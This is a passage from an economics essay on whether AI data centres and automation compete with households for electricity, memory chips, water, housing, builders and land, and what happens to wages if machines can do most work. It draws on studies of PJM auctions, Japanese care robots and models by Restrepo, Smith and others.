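American electricity demand shrank by an average of 0.3% a year from 2014 to 2020, which left room for new users. The research firm Rhodium Group says that many of the forces that kept prices low have weakened since 2021. It says that gas exports and armed conflicts make cheap domestic gas less certain, the long fall in wind and solar costs has ended, and data centres now require investment in the grid. Average US electricity prices have risen almost 29% since 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result.

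The two kinds of study also measure different things, so their results aren't estimates of the same number. Zhou and colleagues look at the wholesale price, which depends on the most expensive plant in use. Watten and colleagues look at the retail bill, which also includes the fixed cost of lines and substations. The Texas figure adds the cost of new lines but doesn't seem to subtract what households would save when data centres paid part of the cost of existing ones. If so, 1.64 cents is somewhat too high, though I doubt the saving would cancel the increase.

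### Will supply catch up?

PJM's latest auction drew little new generating capacity, even though the price had risen elevenfold in four years. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied 525 megawatts, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought. PJM ended up with reserves of 14.7% against a target of 20%. In the terms used earlier, generating capacity there is currently close to a fixed factor.

Part of the reason is that PJM normally holds its auctions more than three years ahead but held the latest one about 23 months ahead, which is too late for most new plants. Watten and colleagues also mention gas turbine backlogs, transformer shortages, tariffs on Chinese solar panels, and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) also cites investors' uncertainty about how many data centres will actually be built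 and what the market's rules will be by the time a plant opens.

The New Jersey report quotes PJM's forecast that peak summer demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030 and 222 in 2036, then more slowly to 253 in 2046. That is an average increase of more than 6 gigawatts a year for the first decade. Companies can end the present scarcity by building more power plants, but on this forecast it could easily last into the 2030s.

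I don't think prices would then fully return to their earlier level. In the Texas model, supply has already caught up, with every plant and line the data centres need, and wholesale prices are still higher than before. Some of the increase would last for as long as the grid needs new plants that cost more than the old ones. But demand may also be lower than expected. Developers have already cancelled some major projects after local opposition. A utility that had built for those projects would have to spread its costs over fewer kilowatt-hours, and households could end up paying for capacity that data centres never used.

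### What governments and grid operators are trying

One common remedy is a special tariff for large users. Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts. These measures should discourage speculative requests and protect households from paying for lines that nobody uses, though Faivre and Cen note that critics see flaws in Ohio's version. They don't protect households from the wholesale effect, which is largest when a data centre uses all the power it promised to.

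PJM has set a cap and a floor on its auction price. PJM (2026) says it agreed both with the governors of its 13 states and the federal regulator, to protect consumers and investors. There is clear evidence that the cap saves customers money. Monitoring Analytics calculated that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $19.3 billion without it, about $3.2 billion more than it did. But a cap doesn't add any electricity supply, and PJM acknowledges that it can reduce investment. This may raise the risk of blackouts, which would offset some of the benefit to customers.

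In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants, and he wants PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Households would then no longer pay prices pushed up by data centres. I find this the most convincing proposal for PJM because it addresses the price itself, although suppliers to both groups would still wait in the same queue for turbines.

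PJM has been working on a more modest plan, a one-off auction to buy the roughly 6.8 gigawatts it is short of. It dropped another idea, which Utility Dive calls "non-capacity-backed load", after wide opposition.

When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants in the Texas model at all 51 grid locations where data centres connect, the increase in households' electricity price fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower wholesale prices. Including data centres in the formula for transmission costs reduces the increase by much less, about 0.23 cents. Even with both changes, households pay more than they would without the data centres. The advantage of local plants also depends on their cost. At a 50% premium, the model built almost as many new transmission lines as before.

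Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. Watten and colleagues argue that delaying connections can avoid price increases entirely if the equipment shortages are temporary. If supply does not grow during the pause, the delay only postpones the increases. Some politicians prefer to tax data centres, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to the centres' electricity use.

### Memory chips

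Phones, laptops and AI servers need DRAM, the fast memory that holds whatever a processor is working on. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. AI processors use a kind called high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked DRAM chips. Manufacturers make it from the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, often in the same factories.

Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer to make as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. If a manufacturer moves 9% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, the market loses 9% of its ordinary memory and data centres gain only about a third of that amount. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM.

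A new memory factory takes years to build, so rising demand mainly pushed up prices. The market research firm TrendForce forecast early in 2026 that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would nearly double in one quarter. Micron had announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could serve larger customers in faster-growing markets. When memory prices rise, phone makers have to raise their own prices, accept a lower profit or put in less memory. Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.

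The memory shortage is probably the clearest current case of AI companies outbidding ordinary buyers for something, although more expensive laptops cause much less hardship than more expensive food. I expect it to be temporary, because memory makers have often built too much after a shortage, which makes prices collapse. In December 2025 Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, and it planned to produce the first wafers at its new Idaho factory in mid-2027. Prices could take longer than usual to fall this time, mainly because AI companies keep raising their orders.

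### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, but the national totals are small. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, not counting the water that power plants use to generate their electricity. That is roughly 200 litres per American for the year, less than the average American uses at home in a day.

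But the strain on a particular town's water supply can be greater than the national average. Faivre and Cen cite accounts from communities near data centres where changes in water pressure interrupted the supply, and they note that local taxpayers often pay to upgrade the system. Data centres also tend to need the most cooling in hot weather, when gardens and farms need the most water.

How long a local water shortage lasts depends on its cause. If the town has too few pipes or treatment plants, it can build more, and the dispute is over who pays. If the river or aquifer is already fully used, the conflict lasts as long as the data centre keeps drawing on it. The operator can switch to recycled water or to a cooling system that evaporates less, but such a system usually uses more electricity.

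## Do machines ease or worsen shortages of housing and care?

Companies that build data centres compete with housebuilders for grid connections, electricians and land. Machines can also push up rents without using any of these, by making other goods cheaper. Both effects count against Thiel's argument, although housing and care look like its strongest cases because machines need neither.

### Robots in place of migrant workers

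Ageing countries have fewer workers for each retired person, and many of them recruit carers and builders from abroad. Those workers need homes, schools for their children and, later, doctors and pensions of their own. A robot that did the same job would provide the labour without adding to demand for any of these.

An essay in the British magazine The Critic makes a version of this case, calling migration as a remedy for an ageing population "entirely self-defeating" and complaining that Britain has fewer working robots than Thailand. A column in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026) also describes machines that "do not age, do not sleep", but says migration between ageing countries and young ones still has a role.

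People who argue for robots are right that migrants grow old. The Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, reports that many immigrants are now reaching retirement age without a pension or health care. Sending workers home before they retire only moves the cost of their old age to poorer countries.

But DeLong's subtraction, in which a foreign worker consumes all the value the job creates, leaves out tax. A migrant carer pays some of her wage in tax, which helps fund other people's pensions. A robot pays no income tax, though its owner may pay tax on the profit. The rest of the carer's wage is income for the people she buys from. If they can easily supply more, her spending does not leave anyone else short.

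Housing is the difficult case because supply often responds slowly to demand. Suppose a city recruits 1,000 carers who live two to a home. If builders can put up 500 more homes at the usual cost, the carers' rent pays for them and other tenants lose nothing. If nobody builds, the carers bid against existing tenants. Some migrants are builders, so a country that admits fewer migrants may also build fewer homes.

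The effect of machines on these shortages also depends on which jobs they can do. *Dreams and reality*, an article by the consultancy Frontier Economics, notes that few voters in the United States, Germany and the UK appreciate how far their governments have relied on migrants to sustain social services. It expects AI's effects to vary widely between sectors. A program that drafts contracts, for example, does not directly help a nursing home that is short of carers.

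### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has gone further than most countries in using robots for care. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The government began subsidising the development of care robots in 2013, and some prefectures have helped nursing homes buy them since 2015. Even so, Japan created a visa in 2019 that admits care workers.

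Eggleston and colleagues found that 26% of the 857 nursing homes they studied in 2017 used at least one robot. Most of the robots were fairly simple. The most common kind, found in 15% of homes, alerts staff when a resident has fallen or got out of bed. About 8% of homes had devices that help staff lift people, including some that staff wear.

Nursing homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than those without. That comparison may be misleading, because homes that struggle to hire have the most reason to buy robots. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home and others planned none, and homes were more likely to have a robot where subsidies were generous. If the prefectures were otherwise alike, any difference in staffing linked to the subsidies should come from the robots, and labour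 markets did look similar in prefectures with and without subsidies.

By this method, robots raised the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total staff by 26%. The whole increase was in people on flexible contracts, who often work part-time. An average home had about 12 care workers on such contracts, and robots roughly doubled that number. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

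This counts against the idea that robots can replace migrants. If a nursing home hires more people when it buys robots, the robots haven't reduced the number of carers who need somewhere to live. Nursing homes with robots were also more likely to have hired immigrants, but the subsidy method showed no clear effect of robots on that hiring.

The size of the staffing effect is doubtful. The estimated increase of 26% is several times the simple difference between homes with and without robots, and it relies on a single year of data and on differences between only 47 prefectures. The survey counted workers, not their hours, so a home that replaced a few full-time staff with a larger number of part-timers would appear to have increased its staff. Some of the extra staff may also have come from other nursing homes, which would make the national gain smaller. The robots also didn't noticeably increase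 revenue. Eggleston and colleagues suggest this is because the homes were nearly full and had little room for new residents.

A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, used data that track nursing homes over time and record which tasks the robots did. It again found that employment and retention rose with robot use, most clearly for monitoring robots. As robots took on a larger share of some tasks, staff put more effort into "human touch" work. Homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. These findings are associations, which could arise because better-run homes buy more robots, but they give no sign that robots worsened residents' care.

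Helping frail people to move is harder for machines. In a research summary for the Cato Institute, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that robots that help residents with everyday movement were associated with more falls. Washing and feeding someone, or calming a person with dementia, still required a human carer in most of these homes. Eggleston and colleagues add that few studies anywhere have found that technology consistently reduces support staff's workload. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 Japanese managers, however, over 85% agreed that lifting robots eased the physical strain on workers.

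The main results date from 2017, before today's AI. Newer systems combine safety monitoring with dementia support, and they help managers plan staff work. Eggleston and colleagues think reliable, affordable care robots are now much closer. A robot that could do a carer's whole shift would avoid the need to house a migrant carer, but the robots in these studies did only parts of the job.

### Homes without a grid connection

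In 2022, housing developers in the west London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow learned that they might have to wait until 2035 for electricity. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints* (2022) explains that data centres had clustered along the M4 motorway to be near fibre-optic cables that continue across the Atlantic. The data centres had taken the local network's remaining capacity for the rest of the decade. Schemes of fewer than 25 homes could still go ahead, but most new homes in London are in larger schemes. The three boroughs had supplied about 11% of London's new homes in 2021, according to the property consultancy Montagu Evans. It gives the example of a delayed 575-home scheme in Southall that already had full planning permission.

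The network company allocated electricity connections in the order that developers accepted its offers, not by price. In the London Assembly's *Written evidence for Planning and Regeneration Committee* (2025), the Greater London Authority says that data-centre developers tend to secure power many years before local planners hear of their projects. Housebuilders often apply for power only after they have planning permission. A data centre can therefore reserve the last of the capacity years before using it.

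The blockage appears to have been serious but mostly temporary. By early 2025, developers had secured electricity connections for 16,944 homes in the affected boroughs, according to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025). The Authority knew of only one scheme that had planning permission, was ready to proceed and still had no connection. By September 2025, developers had secured connections for 21,643 homes.

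These figures count homes that have been promised power, not finished homes. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) says that more than 12,000 homes "were connected by early 2025", which seems overstated. The totals also don't show how long each scheme waited or how many homes developers abandoned.

Most of the relief came from using the existing network better. Developers agreed to take their power in yearly steps, and the network company found enough reserved but unused capacity to offer a connection or an earlier date to all 34 developers the GLA had identified. Inside Housing's *West London council ‘deeply concerned’ that building ban due to electricity shortage* reported that a Hillingdon councillor had called the original story "somewhat scaremongering" and complained about capacity reserved for projects that might never happen. He was right about the reserved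 capacity, though he also said he knew of no affected schemes in his borough.

The network companies' trade body blamed a rush of large batteries as well as data centres, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. The planning consultancy Turley argues that grid companies overestimate how much electrical capacity a new home needs. According to Inside Housing's *Housebuilding being held back by electricity grid miscalculations, research finds*, grid companies typically allow 4.5 kilovolt-amperes per home, while Turley puts the real need at 2 or less. At the higher figure, 1,000 kilovolt-amperes can serve 222 homes, compared with 500 at the lower one. If Turley is right, changing this planning assumption could free more capacity for housing than cancelling several data centres.

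The shortage could return, because work on the high-voltage lines into west London will not finish until 2037. London's 99 data centres already draw about 760 megawatts at their peak, as much as 750,000 homes (Elton, 2026, *London data centres use 750,000 homes' worth of electricity*). West London alone has 29 data centres built or planned (Inside Housing, *Growth of power-hungry data centres delaying new housing in London, committee warns*). In August 2026, after planners approved another near Heathrow, the energy regulator Ofgem warned that such projects could delay investment in the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*).

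Data centres now wait for power too. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, reports that a planned British AI supercomputer cannot get enough power from the grid. Britain's grid operator has been moving from a first come, first served queue to one that prioritises projects that are ready to build. That should stop developers from holding capacity they don't use, but somebody still has to decide whether a finished data centre or a finished block of flats gets the next connection.

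### Electricians and builders

Building a data centre takes many electricians. The electricians' union in the United States says that 45% to 70% of the construction cost goes to electrical contractors. KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders' need for electricians* (2026) reports on Gene Lantrip, who builds houses in Abilene, Texas, near OpenAI's Stargate site. His electrical contractor lost two lead workers and several helpers to the data centre, which Lantrip says pays double, and his houses now take two months longer to finish.

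That is one builder's account, but his problem appears to be common. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* cites a 2026 survey in which 58% of American construction firms said that data centres had increased competition for workers, and 36% said that the centres made vacancies harder to fill. Skillit, a recruitment platform, puts wages on data-centre projects about 32% above those on other construction work, though some of that premium may reflect more skilled or more urgent work. The survey covers the opinions of construction firms of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether fewer homes were built as a result.

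*Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in states where data-centre construction is booming, pay for skilled trades is growing faster than pay in housebuilding. The consultancy Oxford Economics warns that housebuilders could run short of crews, according to *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce* (Once, 2026).

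Higher wages could add to the price of a home, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose a new home costs $400,000, including $100,000 for labour, of which $10,000 pays for electricians. If only the electricians' wages rise by a third, the home costs about $3,300 more, which is less than 1%. If every trade's wages rise by a third, it costs about $33,000 more, or 8%. Skillit finds that data centres also need carpenters, concrete workers and general labourers, so the larger increase is conceivable, though it would take a very large boom to raise every trade's pay that much.

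The supply of electricians grows slowly because training takes years, and about 20,000 a year leave the trade in the United States. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there, which leaves those states with fewer. Some contractors also blame immigration enforcement for part of the shortage. The shortage should ease when the data-centre construction boom ends, since running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one.

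### Land

Data centres take up little land compared with farming. The Stargate buildings near Abilene have about 4 million square feet of floor space, or 92 acres if it were all on one storey. Texas has more than 300 data centres and about 100 more planned. Even if all of them were that big, their buildings would cover about 37,000 acres, less than 0.2% of the land American farmers use to grow maize for ethanol. This figure leaves out the surrounding grounds and any solar farms that supply the power, but the gap is wide enough that the land under the buildings is unlikely to affect food prices.

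Some places can still lose fields to data centres. The Colne Valley Regional Park, a conservation partnership west of London, told the London Assembly that planners have allowed five data centres around the village of Iver, all on Green Belt land, where planning rules restrict most building. National Grid is also extending the Iver substation onto farmland to serve data centres. The park opposes these developments and doesn't give the acreage. Since the rules also restrict housing on this land, housebuilders probably lose more from data centres using the substation's power than from the loss of the fields.

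### Mortgages

Housebuyers and AI companies also compete to borrow from the same pool of savings. When companies borrow heavily to build data centres, lenders can charge everyone higher interest, including people who want a mortgage. How far rates rise depends on how easily lenders can find more money, at home or abroad, and on how central banks respond. Government borrowing and expected inflation also affect these rates, so it is hard to isolate AI's effect.

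Even a small rise in interest rates would matter to a household. On a 30-year mortgage of $300,000, raising the rate from 6% to 6.1% adds about $19 to the monthly payment, slightly more than the $16.40 increase in a household's monthly bill in the Texas electricity model. A rise to 6.5% would add about $98. Only people with new or variable-rate loans would pay this increase, but higher rates also make it more expensive for developers to build.

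### When other goods get cheaper

Machines can raise rents even if they use no land, labour or electricity that housing needs. In a town with a fixed number of homes, for example, each household might have an income of 100 and spend 40 on manufactured goods, 30 on rent and 30 on everything else. If machines then halve the price of manufactured goods and households buy the same amount as before, each saves 20.

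Suppose households put half of a gain of 20 towards a better home and half towards everything else. They all bid more for the same homes, so rent rises from 30 to 40 and nobody gets a better home. Households are still better off, because they have as many goods as before and 10 more to spend on other things, but landlords get half of the benefit.

Some tenants end up worse off. A pensioner who spent 10 on manufactured goods saves 5 when their price halves, but she must pay 10 more in rent to stay in her flat. She has to cut other spending or move, even though no machine was competing for the flat.

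The result depends on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. If households buy twice as many goods, they still spend 40 on them and rents stay the same. If they buy more than twice as many, they have less left for housing and rents fall. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives the same condition in a formal model, where rents rise only if total spending on the automated good falls. Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations and drafting, and according to the paper's disclosure, a human must still check the proofs. But the condition doesn't depend on the proofs, because it follows from the household budget above as long as people divide their remaining money in fixed proportions.

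Cheaper food could well raise rents by leaving people more money to spend on housing. The ethanol studies found that demand for staple crops barely responds to price, so if staples became cheaper, people would have nearly all of the saving left for other purchases. Cheaper AI services may instead leave people less to spend on other things, because use of these services has grown faster than the power needed for each task has fallen.

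New building limits the rise in rents. If the supply of homes in the example had an elasticity of 1, rents would rise by about 15% instead of 33%. Homeowners don't pay the higher rent, and they gain if they sell and move somewhere cheaper. Tenants in places where it is hard to build are the most exposed.

Families who spend less on goods may also use the savings to buy more hours of care. That would raise carers' pay and the price of care, at least at first. But people who lose other jobs to machines can train as carers, so the supply of care can grow faster than the number of homes within walking distance of a city centre, which changes very slowly.

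## If machines do the work, can people still afford what they need?

The households in the last example kept their income of 100 while machines made their goods cheaper, but someone who loses their job to a machine is worse off. If an automated bakery replaces a baker, the machines don't compete with her for bread, and the price of a loaf may even fall from $3 to $2. But without a wage, she has to pay for it out of savings, benefits or someone else's income.

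Even if Thiel is right that machines add nothing to the demand for food and housing, people can still be unable to afford what they need if their pay falls faster than prices. Friedman describes a hopeful case in which someone has to take a job at half the pay, but everything they buy costs a quarter of what it used to, so they can buy twice as much. Whether this happens depends on how far pay falls and whether the price of every necessity falls with it.

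### Manchester and the potato fields

DeLong doubted that the surplus would reach workers' pay. In his version of the PayPal story, one person with a computer system does work that would have taken 1,000 people a generation earlier, and Thiel expected the middle class to receive the whole gain. DeLong replied in his World Economic Forum article that high output does not by itself bring a worker high pay.

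He compared this to the old puzzle of why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, although people need water to live. The price of water depends on what one more litre is worth to someone who already has plenty. Similarly, PayPal doesn't have to pay its fraud analyst what the work of 1,000 people is worth. It only has to pay enough to stop her from taking another job, or to attract a replacement if she leaves. (If very few people could do her job, she could hold out for more.)

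DeLong's example is Manchester in the 1840s, where factory workers were more productive than any workers before them. Yet in his account their wages depended on what they could have earned by going back to the potato fields of pre-famine Ireland. The mills could pay little because that alternative was so poor.

DeLong writes that workers did better from about 1850 to 1970, when wages first rose in line with productivity and then incomes became more equal. Machines that replaced muscle created more jobs tending machines than they destroyed, and richer customers wanted more services from other people. He thought the same might happen when machines took over routine brainwork, but called it "far from being a safe bet". The more kinds of work machines can do well, the fewer good alternatives a worker has when an employer makes a poor offer.

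### Better at everything, but busy elsewhere

The economics blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026, he argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything.

His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle behind the standard defence of free trade. Under this principle, who should do a task depends on what each person gives up by doing it. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

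Smith applies this to a fixed amount of computing power. In a one-hour appointment, an AI doctor using it produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer instead. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them. If the AI sees the patient, the human doctor has to do other work worth less than $200, and they produce less than $1,200 between them. The human doctor therefore keeps her job, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in an appointment.

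This depends on compute being scarce. On Smith's figures, matching the human doctor takes a fifth of the compute, which would earn $400 in engineering, so the doctor is cheaper. But if compute became so plentiful that its best remaining use was worth only $500, matching her would cost $100, and she couldn't charge more than that.

Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and that people's spending then raises the value of AI's best uses. He thinks the value lost by diverting AI to lesser tasks would therefore keep rising "without limit", however much compute there is. In a country with an income of $10 million per person, he suggests, people would happily pay $300 for a haircut. But this argument requires demand for AI's best work to grow at least as fast as the supply of compute, which comparative advantage does not guarantee.

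*On Comparative Advantage & AGI* objects that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, though each has a comparative advantage in something. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their present wages. Smith himself claims only that good jobs are possible, and he worries that the owners of AI could become far richer than everyone else.

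### Smith's exception for energy

Smith's argument also has an exception. Comparative advantage protects workers when AI is short of something people don't need, such as chips, but it may not protect them when AI is short of energy, which people need too. If AI's owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

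He compares this to the fate of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but became much rarer once motor vehicles arrived. In his account, the main problem was that horses needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that land and labor became more valuable in other uses. Feed was less of a problem because calories were getting cheaper. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* reports that the number of horses in Europe has fallen by 90% since 1890.

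Smith also gives two examples involving people rather than machines. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. In the repost he says AI's use of land and energy is the real economic danger, and he favours laws to limit how much of each data centres can use.

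In 2024 Smith thought that chips were more likely than energy to limit AI. He noted that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time. The power shortage in PJM's auctions makes his view less reassuring, at least for that region. Chips and electricity can also run short together, in which case the chip shortage gives workers some protection from competition with AI while the electricity shortage raises their bills.

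### Pay tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out where wages would end up if computers could do all economically valuable work and the amount of compute kept growing. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (Restrepo sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.)

He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

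Restrepo explains why people and machines would not keep specialising the way countries do when they trade. The machines would produce more and more of their goods while people went on producing the same amount of theirs. To keep growing, the economy would also need more of the bottleneck goods that people produce, so some compute would move into that work.

At that point, a person who does a job saves the compute that the job would otherwise take. The wage in bottleneck work becomes

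wage = value of one unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the job

People who do the remaining human-only work earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable. So wages don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy.

Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute, and the economy also has 100 units of compute. Workers then receive half of all income. If the economy's compute grows to 9,900 units, workers earn the same wages as before, but those wages are only 1% of all income.

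Restrepo's model contradicts Smith's claim that AI's opportunity cost keeps rising. In the model, the value of an extra unit of compute settles at a fixed level because the economy can spread new compute across every kind of bottleneck work. Demand for compute grows, but supply grows just as fast. If machines remained unable to do some necessary work, wages for that work could continue to rise, which is closer to Smith's view.

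The speed of the transition also matters to workers. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If compute is plentiful and companies are only waiting for better software, a group of workers' pay drops suddenly once AI can do their last remaining task.

### Could people go back to the old ways?

Restrepo also finds, more comfortingly, that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines workers setting up a zone without AGI, where they go on producing as before. If a group could produce more there than it adds to the new economy, moving the group there would raise total output. But a competitive economy in his model already makes the best use of its workers, so no such move could raise output. Together, workers must therefore earn at least as much in the new economy as they did before AGI.

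The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In practice, farmers and builders also need land and materials. Friedman objected that workers who own neither would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo accepts this and writes that with other finite resources "the logic breaks down".

He gives two more reasons for optimism. One is that AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. The other is that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, not counting what the owners of compute earn. But that total can rise while wages fall. If wages fall from 60 to 30 while income from land rises from 40 to 90, the total grows from 100 to 120. A worker who owns her share of the land is better off, but a tenant who owns no land loses half her income.

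### A worker on $20 a day

Suppose a worker earns $40 a day and spends $12 of it on food and $18 on housing. Then computers become able to do her job for $20 a day, so no employer will pay her more than that. The table adds the changes one at a time.

| | Wage | Food | Housing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $40 | $12 | $18 | $10 |
| Computing can replace her | $20 | $12 | $18 | −$10 |
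| Machines make food cheaper | $20 | $2 | $18 | $0 |
| Machines' demand raises housing costs | $20 | $2 | $25 | −$7 |

A day's pay now buys her ten days of food, up from just over three. She would have managed if her rent had not risen. Restrepo's model cannot show this problem because its economy makes a single product, so the prices of food and housing can't change separately.

Rent can stay at $25 only if someone can pay it, perhaps a company that wants the site or people who live on profits from machines. If every possible tenant earned $20 and nobody else wanted the land, landlords would have to accept less. The worker could also share her home with one other person. If each paid $12.50, she would have $5.50 left, so the shortfall might cause overcrowding before homelessness.

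Friedman argues that goods in a highly automated world would have to be very cheap, because otherwise people could still compete in making them. This seems right for goods whose main cost is labour. The argument doesn't apply to housing when the main cost is land, because a worker can't undercut a landlord by building a home on land she can't afford.

A shortage can also raise the cap on her wage. Suppose $5 of the $20 cost of replacing her pays for electricity, and her food, heating and lighting take $3 of energy. If the price of energy doubles, replacing her costs $5 more and living costs her $3 more. If her pay rises with the cap, she is $2 better off. But if the computing needs only $1 of electricity, her pay can rise by only $1 while her costs still rise by $3.

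A shortage of a shared input hurts a worker when she needs more of it than the machine that would replace her. Land is probably one such input, since a server takes up much less room than a bedroom. This is similar to Tilman's rule in ecology, that when species compete for a single resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of it displaces the others.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter applied the same reasoning to everything a person needs. He argued that if AI can fully replace people and takes fewer physical resources than keeping a person alive, it would make more sense to use those resources for more AI. Another participant thought running out of jobs might not be bad, because that much automation would greatly increase wealth per person. The worker on $20 would benefit only if some of that wealth reached her.

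### When robots take the workers' tools

Workers can end up worse off even when land isn't scarce. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) models an economy in which tools and robots compete for savings. People work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. Those savings can pay for tools, which are useful only with workers, or for robots, which produce goods on their own.

When robots improve, savers put more money into them and less into tools. Each worker then has fewer tools, produces less and earns less. With lower pay, young people also save less, which leaves less money to invest for the next generation.

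In the simplest version, better robots make later generations worse off when

*c* / (1 − *c*) > *s*

where *c* is the share of income in ordinary production that goes to the owners of tools, and *s* is the share of their income that young people save. Sachs and colleagues' first simulation uses about a third for *c* and 30% for *s*. The left side is then about 0.5, well above 0.3.

With those values, doubling robots' productivity cuts wages by 29%. People consume 29% less when young, but 41% more when old because their savings earn a higher return. Given the model's weights on the two periods, this is as bad as losing about 13% of consumption throughout life. The only generation that gains is the one that worked at the old wages and retired on the new returns.

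This differs from Restrepo's result because his workers need no tools, so the arrival of AGI takes nothing away from them. In Sachs and colleagues' model, workers who wanted to carry on without robots would need tools, but the same savings pay for both tools and robots, and savers would rather buy robots.

The harm is not inevitable. When Sachs and colleagues added goods that robots cannot make to their model, small improvements in robots could still hurt people, but large enough improvements led to lasting growth. Robots then produced so much that people would pay more for human-made goods, and wages rose. Taxing retirees' income from capital and giving the money to young workers could also make every generation better off. In one simulation, this required a tax of about 70%.

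The model may exaggerate the problem, because in the model only the young save and retirees spend everything. Real robot owners would probably reinvest part of their profits, which could leave more money for tools.

### Who would buy the goods?

Thiel saw it as an advantage that computers consume nothing. Some people now worry that if machines do the work but buy nothing, companies might be left without customers.

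Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is an imaginary memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38%. Companies in the story lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI. The workers then buy less, so companies that sell to them automate further to protect their profits. The memo describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the wider economy.

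Citrini Research calls this a scenario, not a prediction. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) strengthens the worry by modeling why companies might not stop even if they all saw the danger.

Suppose seven firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs $100, and AI can do the job for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and they spend half of any income on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore costs the seven firms $35 in sales, but the firm that makes the layoff loses only $5 of that, and its six rivals lose the rest.

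Some jobs are also harder to automate than others. If the extra cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, which means 65% of its jobs. If the firms acted together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. Automation adds an average of about $1.60 to profit per original job when firms act separately and $6.10 when they act together, so owners lose out as well as workers when firms act separately.

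An agreement among the firms would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job fixes the problem. In this example the tax would be $30, the part of the lost sales that a firm now ignores. A universal basic income doesn't change how much firms automate, since everyone receives it whatever a firm decides. But it raises living standards, which is more urgent for someone who can't pay the rent.

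The model is weaker evidence for a general slump. It covers one sector, and in the basic version owners spend nothing there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits in the sector, but money that leaves one sector may go to another. The basic model also has no unsold goods, because the price falls until customers buy everything. The calculation of losses includes only wages and profits, so it leaves out what customers gain from the lower price.

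### Owners as customers

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities answered Citrini Research in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Its main point is that income from capital doesn't disappear, because owners can spend or reinvest their profits and governments can tax them.

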